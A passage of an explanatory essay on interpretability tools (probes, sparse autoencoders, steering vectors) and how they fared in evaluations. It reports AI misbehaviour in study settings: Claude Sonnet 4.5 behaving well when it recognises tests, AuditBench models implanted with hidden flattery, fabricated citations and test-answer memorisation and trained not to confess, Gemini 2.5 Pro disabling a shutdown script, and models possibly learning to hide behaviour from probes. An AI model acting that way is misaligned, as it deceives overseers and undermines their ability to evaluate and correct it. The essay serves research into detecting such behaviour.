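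They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count. They tested the probes on shifted data, using 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous requests that the probes had not seen in training.

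They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted data, where it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

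Smith's team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, to see whether the autoencoder was losing information. The AUROC fell by about 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the shifted prompts, or 0.039 with the autoencoders trained on chat. So the reconstruction leaves out information about harmful intent that matters mainly for the shifted prompts.

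The team offered several explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts and that the autoencoder may lack some of the features it needs. A later experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The first such test, in 2022, was much more encouraging, but a real network's features may not resemble the artificial ones in either test.

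Sparse autoencoders did help Smith's team find a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. Without that cleanup, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns, so the autoencoders contributed to its near-perfect score even though it outperformed them.

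### A wider test of probing

A single task might suit sparse autoencoders poorly, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

To build a probe from a sparse autoencoder, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. They then tested whether adding the autoencoder probes to a practitioner's options would improve results on new data, assuming the practitioner tries every available method and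 keeps the one that does best on validation data.

Adding an autoencoder probe to the options can lower a researcher's test score if she picks whichever probe does best in validation. Suppose her best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while the autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. She picks the autoencoder probe and loses 0.01 on the test. When there was plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

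Kantamneni's group expected the autoencoders to do better when data were poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with test data shifted by changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, they often did worse than logistic regression.

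Some of the autoencoder probes relied on irrelevant features. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the method picked eight features, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. The group asked a language model to rank the features by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This improved the scores on shifted data for two of the three tasks they tried, by 0.024 and 0.052.

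Anthropic researchers had reported that autoencoder probes were slightly better than simple ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while simple probes often use a single token. Kantamneni's group built a better simple probe that learns which tokens to give weight to, as an attention head does, and autoencoder probes did not consistently beat it. The group also found faulty data without autoencoders, by looking at the texts that produced the strongest responses in an ordinary probe.

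Both groups had reasons to hope for a different result. Smith's team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that both groups used on Gemma, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. That makes the negative findings more credible. It also means that researchers from the program did much to strengthen the baselines, and the autoencoders might have looked better against the probes of 2016.

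### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each layer come from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so an autoencoder feature supposedly represents each one. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The benchmark measures how well a method detects the concept in new text and how well it makes Gemma write about it.

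In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it toward a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero. Wu's group used half of the instructions to choose the strength of each steering vector and the rest to measure the score.

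The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, the group's own method, trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
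| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. Among the steering methods, the difference between averages beat the autoencoder on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that counted words without using the model scored 0.914. This makes the autoencoder's score of 0.695 look worse.

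The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but close to the worst for steering, so the direction that best separates two classes may be a poor one to push along. The difference between the classes' averages steers better, as one might expect from EleutherAI's proof about pushing in that direction.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be unfair to autoencoders. A language model wrote the feature labels, which often describe single words when the feature may represent something broader. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the autoencoder on a concept its feature doesn't represent, while the other methods learn the concept from examples. Choosing the feature with labeled data fixed most of the problem with detection but did not improve steering.

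Jørgensen and Hansen offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They relabeled Gemma Scope features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as detecting a post if it was active on more than a set share of the post's tokens, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts each feature detected. After discarding rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

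On several forums, steering with these features in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Skipping the output check made only a modest difference, so features that detected a topic well usually also steered toward it. This is surprising because the linear probe steers so badly.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features that best matched a tag, while the LoRA score comes from Wu's group and its own list of concepts. Clearer labels also made prompting more effective. The autoencoders' improvement still suggests that AxBench underestimated them, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed labeled examples to get it, and labeled examples are enough to compute a difference between averages.

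### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic had a practical reason to compare the two kinds of direction. When it ran its existing tests for misaligned behavior on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of such behavior had dropped to 0%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't recognize a test. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

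The original account is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's tests of the model. Transformer's news article about the card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, describes the result more cautiously than the jump from 0% to 8% suggests. It reports that misaligned behavior increased in some cases, but that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

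Lindsey's team tried both sparse autoencoder features and vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives an example of such a pair, in which one prompt presents what follows as fiction and the other presents it as real. Google DeepMind's researchers say that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which the autoencoders did not beat despite the years of work behind them. The ActAdd paper describes how to compute such a vector.

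The autoencoders were useful for another part of the investigation. Hua writes that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often as training went on. This gave the researchers evidence that the model was becoming more aware of tests, whether or not it mentioned them.

Google DeepMind's researchers use the case to argue for simple methods, so they had an interest in emphasizing the plain vector. They also say that the project was not mechanistic interpretability but suited researchers from that field, who are used to working with a model's internals. By their account, mechanistic interpretability researchers did the work using a method from an older line of research.

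### Looking for hidden behaviors

In the Sonnet case, AxBench and the probing experiments, everyone knew what they were looking for. Scoring a probe requires labels, and anyone with labels can train a simple probe. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commenter objected that such results matter little to people who want autoencoders only for discovering features they had not anticipated. The commenter had hoped autoencoders would be useful for more than that, and so still considered the results bad news.

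*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing discovery. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviors such as flattering users, making up citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They implanted each of 14 behaviors with either example conversations or invented documents describing the behavior, and trained the models not to confess using two methods of differing effectiveness. The combinations gave them 56 models.

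The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri's team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs, such as openings for the target to continue, and showed the agent all the results. The three versions, none of which examined the target's internals, reached 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat.

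The tools that use activations were less successful. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and a steering vector for honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, which misled the agent. The two best internal tools were a steering vector built from text that prompts a model to confess, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. On the models with the stronger training against confession, internal tools reduced the agent's success by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

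Autoencoders clearly helped the agent find one behavior, a model's tendency to criticize AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. In one version of that model, the agent found the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But it found the behavior in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

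The agent may also have failed to use good evidence. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passes a programming test by memorizing the expected answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A person might have done better with the same list of features. The implanted behaviors are also narrow, and fine-tuning of this kind can leave unusually obvious traces in a model, so auditing may be harder when a behavior emerges without being implanted.

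Sheshadri and colleagues cite other comparisons that were more favorable to tools that examine a model's internals. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and three of four teams of human investigators found it. Google DeepMind's researchers list extracting that kind of hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Julian Minder and colleagues had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison subtracts one set of activations from the other, which doesn't require circuits.

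The other successes on Google DeepMind's list are discoveries. Researchers used these methods to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that a model may plan ahead while it writes. The evidence for planning came from Anthropic's attribution graphs, which have no simple baseline for comparison. But once researchers have found a behavior, they can collect examples of it and train a probe. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that autoencoders are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that a purpose-built dataset works better for studying something specific.

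### Probes in deployed models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. It focuses on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to detect because they can look very much like requests for help with defense.

A company can have a second language model read every prompt, but if that model is as capable as the first, the cost of serving users may double. A probe costs almost nothing extra, because the main model computes the activations anyway. For a prompt with $n$ tokens, the simplest version averages the probe's score over all of them,

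$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$. Kramár's team found that probes trained on short prompts became unreliable on long ones. Training on long prompts was expensive, so they designed better ways of combining the token scores.

Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined probes with a language model, letting the probe decide when its score was very high or very low and passing uncertain cases to the language model. One such combination, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The team does not claim that probes can stop a determined attacker.

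Kramár's team credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper. They credit a 2001 computer-vision paper with the idea of passing uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute, and they trace one of their ways of combining scores to text classifiers from 2011 and 2014. They also build on probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who studied the same combination of classifiers in 2025. The design doesn't need a circuit or a sparse autoencoder.

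One component, the attention probe, does come from the program's own experiments. The team builds its better probes on it and credits it to Kantamneni's group, which had used it as a baseline against sparse autoencoders. Five of the seven people who wrote the Gemini paper had co-written Kantamneni's paper or Smith's. Arthur Conmy, who shares first authorship with Kramár, had worked on the indirect-object circuit and on ACDC.

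Smith's team had set out to show that autoencoders were useful and was surprised that a linear probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly. The team wrote at the time that AI companies could already use such probes for cheap monitoring. Google might have deployed probes anyway, since the cost savings are large and other groups were working on the same idea, but the failed test of autoencoders probably made this team try them sooner.

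## Who credits whom: citations, communities and software

The Google researchers who built probes for Gemini credited the method to Alain and Bengio. Many other people first learn about linear probes in surveys, workshops and tutorials on mechanistic interpretability, alongside steering vectors, the logit lens and concept erasure. They could conclude that researchers trying to reverse-engineer neural networks invented all four, though the people who put this material together mostly don't claim that.

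### Where two surveys place the tools

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, sort interpretability research into four approaches. Behavioral research compares a model's inputs with its outputs, and attributional research identifies which parts of an input mattered most. Concept-based research looks for high-level concepts in a model's representations. Mechanistic research works up from neurons and layers towards a complete account of the computation, ideally one as explicit as pseudocode. Under this scheme, probing and representation engineering are concept-based rather than mechanistic.

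Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability draws on observational methods, "with many of these methods preceding the field itself". They still include probes and the logit lens among the field's core methods, because mechanistic researchers use them.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability, which starts from a human concept and looks for the parts of the network that match it. This definition includes probes in the field, whereas Bereska and Gavves had treated them as borrowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, put the survey together on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and its 29 authors include Nanda, Conmy and Wattenberg.

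| Tool | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One of the observational methods, many of them older than the field | "first introduced in NLP", in 2015 |
| Logit lens | nostalgebraist, 2020 | nostalgebraist, 2020 |
| Concept erasure | INLP, as one of several methods that causal abstraction unifies | A way to find directions the network uses, not just ones a probe can read |
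| Steering | Part of representation engineering, which is top-down | "derived from mechanistic interpretability insights" |

The two surveys disagree about credit only for steering. Sharkey's group also writes that Turner's team was "directly inspired by the Linear Representation Hypothesis", the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The ActAdd paper does cite that hypothesis, but Turner's own account starts from shard theory, and the hypothesis goes back to Mikolov's word vectors, years before the program. Sharkey's coauthors Nanda and Wattenberg were close to these events, which would normally make the survey a reliable source, but it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

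Kalajdzievski makes a narrower, more defensible claim in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*. He credits mechanistic interpretability with "substantial evidence" for the hypothesis and attributes steering only to unspecified studies.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, also credits interpretability with improving steering, not inventing it. It says that causal abstraction "improved internal LLM steering" and that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Its earliest example is a 2013 method that Zeiler and Fergus used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, so it defends interpretability as a whole.

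### How the label spread

Definitions of mechanistic interpretability have loosened within the field. In 2024, the organizers of the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, defined their subject as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". In their proposal for the 2026 edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call it "the study of how neural networks function". Linear probes, which fit the 2024 definition poorly, easily meet the 2026 one.

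The call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work on "all aspects" of mechanistic interpretability, from new methods to applications, and allowed papers that had already appeared elsewhere. A researcher could present a probe at a language conference and then again at this workshop, so the program shows what people now count as part of the field but not where the work came from.

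Nanda's 2022 guide had already avoided a strict technical definition. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, who works on language models, suggested in 2024 that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe an incentive to adopt the label "mechanistic". Students need advisors and funders need people to fund, so many language researchers began to use it for their own work to show that they were taking part in the discussion. Some of the older tools may therefore have entered the field because the people already using them relabeled their work, without anyone in the program taking the tools up.

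### Two communities and a complaint

The researchers who relabeled their work had built their own field. Language researchers were publishing detailed studies of neural models by 2016, though many struggled to find an audience before the BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, added an interpretability track. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that it had been the field's largest workshop for several years.

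Machine-learning researchers paid little attention to this work, because they mostly thought of their subject as computer vision. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Olah's group was then working on vision, where its approach was new. When it turned to language in 2021, it entered a subject that others had been studying for five years.

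The people who followed Olah's group into studying language models often came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning. Many of them worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival and thought that understanding models would reduce the danger. They published on forums partly by choice, because some in the AI safety community opposed publishing interpretability findings at all, fearing this would speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that each side misread the other. The newcomers may have thought language researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, when many of those researchers didn't know the forums existed.

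Once the newcomers began to publish in academic venues, language researchers complained that they were presenting old work as new. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". That year Shauli Ravfogel, who had led the work on INLP, objected that a result from the newer community had already been published. Yoav Artzi compared another result to an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, though he conceded that modern models probably do much better.

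Belinkov made the most specific complaint. He welcomed the representation engineering paper by Zou, Dan Hendrycks and their co-authors as important, but said that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the omissions included direct precedents and improved baselines. The criticism seems fair, but the paper's approach was defined in opposition to circuits research, so the criticism is evidence that AI safety researchers overlooked older work on language models, not that the reverse-engineering program did.

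These complaints are all short social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote with permission. They don't compare the disputed papers with their predecessors or count how many results were duplicates. Their better evidence is that popular tutorials often started the history of language-model interpretability in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could finish one without hearing of Hewitt and Liang.

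Most of the papers behind the four tools credit earlier work better than the tutorials do. Li's Othello team cited Alain and Bengio for probes, Turner's team took the term "steering vector" from Subramani's team, and the tuned-lens paper acknowledged both nostalgebraist and Alain and Bengio. The complaint about credit therefore applies more to how people learned about the tools than to the people who developed them.

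Some of the newcomers accepted part of the criticism. Nanda conceded that his community was engaging more with academic conferences, but not with the specialized language venues. The ACL's preprint policy had discouraged submissions, and the ACL has since changed it. Belinkov urged mechanistic researchers to submit to BlackboxNLP, and the 2023 workshop invited some of them to a panel about the divide.

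The two communities now influence each other. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for the 2025 workshop, including CE-Bench, which tests sparse autoencoders using pairs of contrasting stories.

Sorting papers into two communities by their lead authors' backgrounds is a reasonable way to describe a social divide, but it can't show who influenced whom, and it works poorly for mixed teams such as the one behind LEACE.

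Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, which has the most to gain from a history that stresses who came first, though they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda before publishing it. They write that the newer community is "responsible for [interpretability's] newfound popularity", and any bias toward the older one would make that praise more credible.

### How the program spread tools it did not invent

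The strongest case for the program is that it took methods from a specialist literature and gave far more people a reason and the means to use them.

Researchers in natural language processing argued for years about how powerful a probe should be, because a powerful one may learn the task by itself. Bereska and Gavves argue that the linear representation hypothesis resolves the problem. If networks store concepts as directions, a linear probe's failure is evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept explicitly. If a more complex probe then succeeds, it has probably combined simpler features that the network does represent.

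This happened with Othello. The argument depends on the hypothesis being right, and a probe can also fail because of poor training data. But someone with a failed probe can use the argument to decide what to try next, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't help with that.

Software also made these methods easier to use. TransformerLens, the library that Nanda built, loads an open language model, names each intermediate activation, and lets the user read or change it while the model runs. General-purpose libraries such as PyTorch already allowed this, but the user had to find out how each model arranged its layers. With TransformerLens, collecting activations for a probe or adding a steering vector takes a few lines of code. Subramani's group had steered GPT-2 without TransformerLens, but Turner's team used it, and it made steering easy enough for a student to try in an afternoon.

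The program's growth also depended on training. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Its scholars work with mentors on AI safety research, and in the summer of 2024 they spent ten weeks in Berkeley on subjects that included mechanistic interpretability. One scholar from that group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools that other newcomers could use.

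Philanthropists concerned about AI risk paid for much of the research, and student societies at elite universities provided free meals at discussions of it. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that excitement about mechanistic interpretability was greatest among people who had not yet started a PhD. Some of them would presumably have worked in another part of AI safety or left AI if the field had offered only probes and control tasks.

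The funding is harder to credit to the program, because donors who feared that a model might deceive its developers had a reason to pay for any method of studying its internals. Without the program, they might have funded top-down work or other approaches to safety.

Measuring the program's effect on uptake would require counting the papers that use each tool each year, recording whether they cite the program's work or the older literature, and allowing for the rapid growth of research on language models. If the number of papers using probes grew tenfold over some period while the number of papers on language models grew eightfold, growth in the subject would explain most of the increase. The program and all other causes together would account for the remaining factor of 1.25.

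Nobody seems to have published such a count. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the 2025 NeurIPS workshop attracted over 600 people. That shows the field is popular, but not what its members would otherwise have been doing. BlackboxNLP was also popular before many language researchers had heard of the program, so interest in these tools would have grown anyway. The evidence that the program made it grow faster is mainly the judgment of people who watched it happen.

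### What leading researchers now want from the program

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its strategy in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to think it had measured progress badly. The team had kept improving how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations for a given number of active features, without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed. It no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering, though it doesn't want everyone else to stop. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task to stand in for that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

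One of the team's examples needed no access to the model's internals. Researchers had given Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and warned it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. To find out whether it was resisting shutdown on purpose, the team read the reasoning it wrote before acting. Gemini seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

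Nanda's team says that this broader work is not mechanistic interpretability, but that people trained in the field have skills and tools useful for it. The team's record supports the point about skills, since researchers who had worked on circuits and autoencoders went on to build Google's misuse probes. The team also says that the ambitious work has produced some practical tools.

The announcement also weakens the argument that the program spread simple tools. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased toward elaborate, intellectually satisfying techniques, and that this often leads to poor decisions. If so, the program may have recruited many people who could have been using probes and steering vectors, and kept them on other work for a year or more. Whether it sped up the use of simple tools overall depends on how many of those people would have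 worked on interpretability without it.

Before DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had called the search for mechanisms misguided in a 2025 essay that argued for working from the top down. Hendrycks has long held this view, and says he deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. After the announcement, he said that the outcome had been foreseeable and that the mechanistic approach had dominated for years. He also has a stake in the top-down approach, because he co-authored the representation engineering paper. If the dominance of circuits research drew people away from top-down work, the program could even have hindered steering. But ActAdd, whose inventors had ties to the program, appeared before Hendrycks's group published.

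Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture. Understanding the mechanism is like using a proper debugger, where the programmer sees at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

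Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, not counting ordinary neurons. His group has explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding the field can devise. He thinks this shows the field still has clear targets, although a skeptic could see it as a reason to stop.

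Gao bases his case on the value of full understanding and does not present probes or steering vectors as benefits of the program. His case would therefore hold even if the program had contributed nothing to the simple tools. One reader objected that no one could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a less complete understanding would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

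Another reader supported Gao with an argument that applies directly to probes. If developers use a probe to detect bad behavior and then train the model until the probe no longer detects it, the model may learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the behavior might be able to fix its cause.
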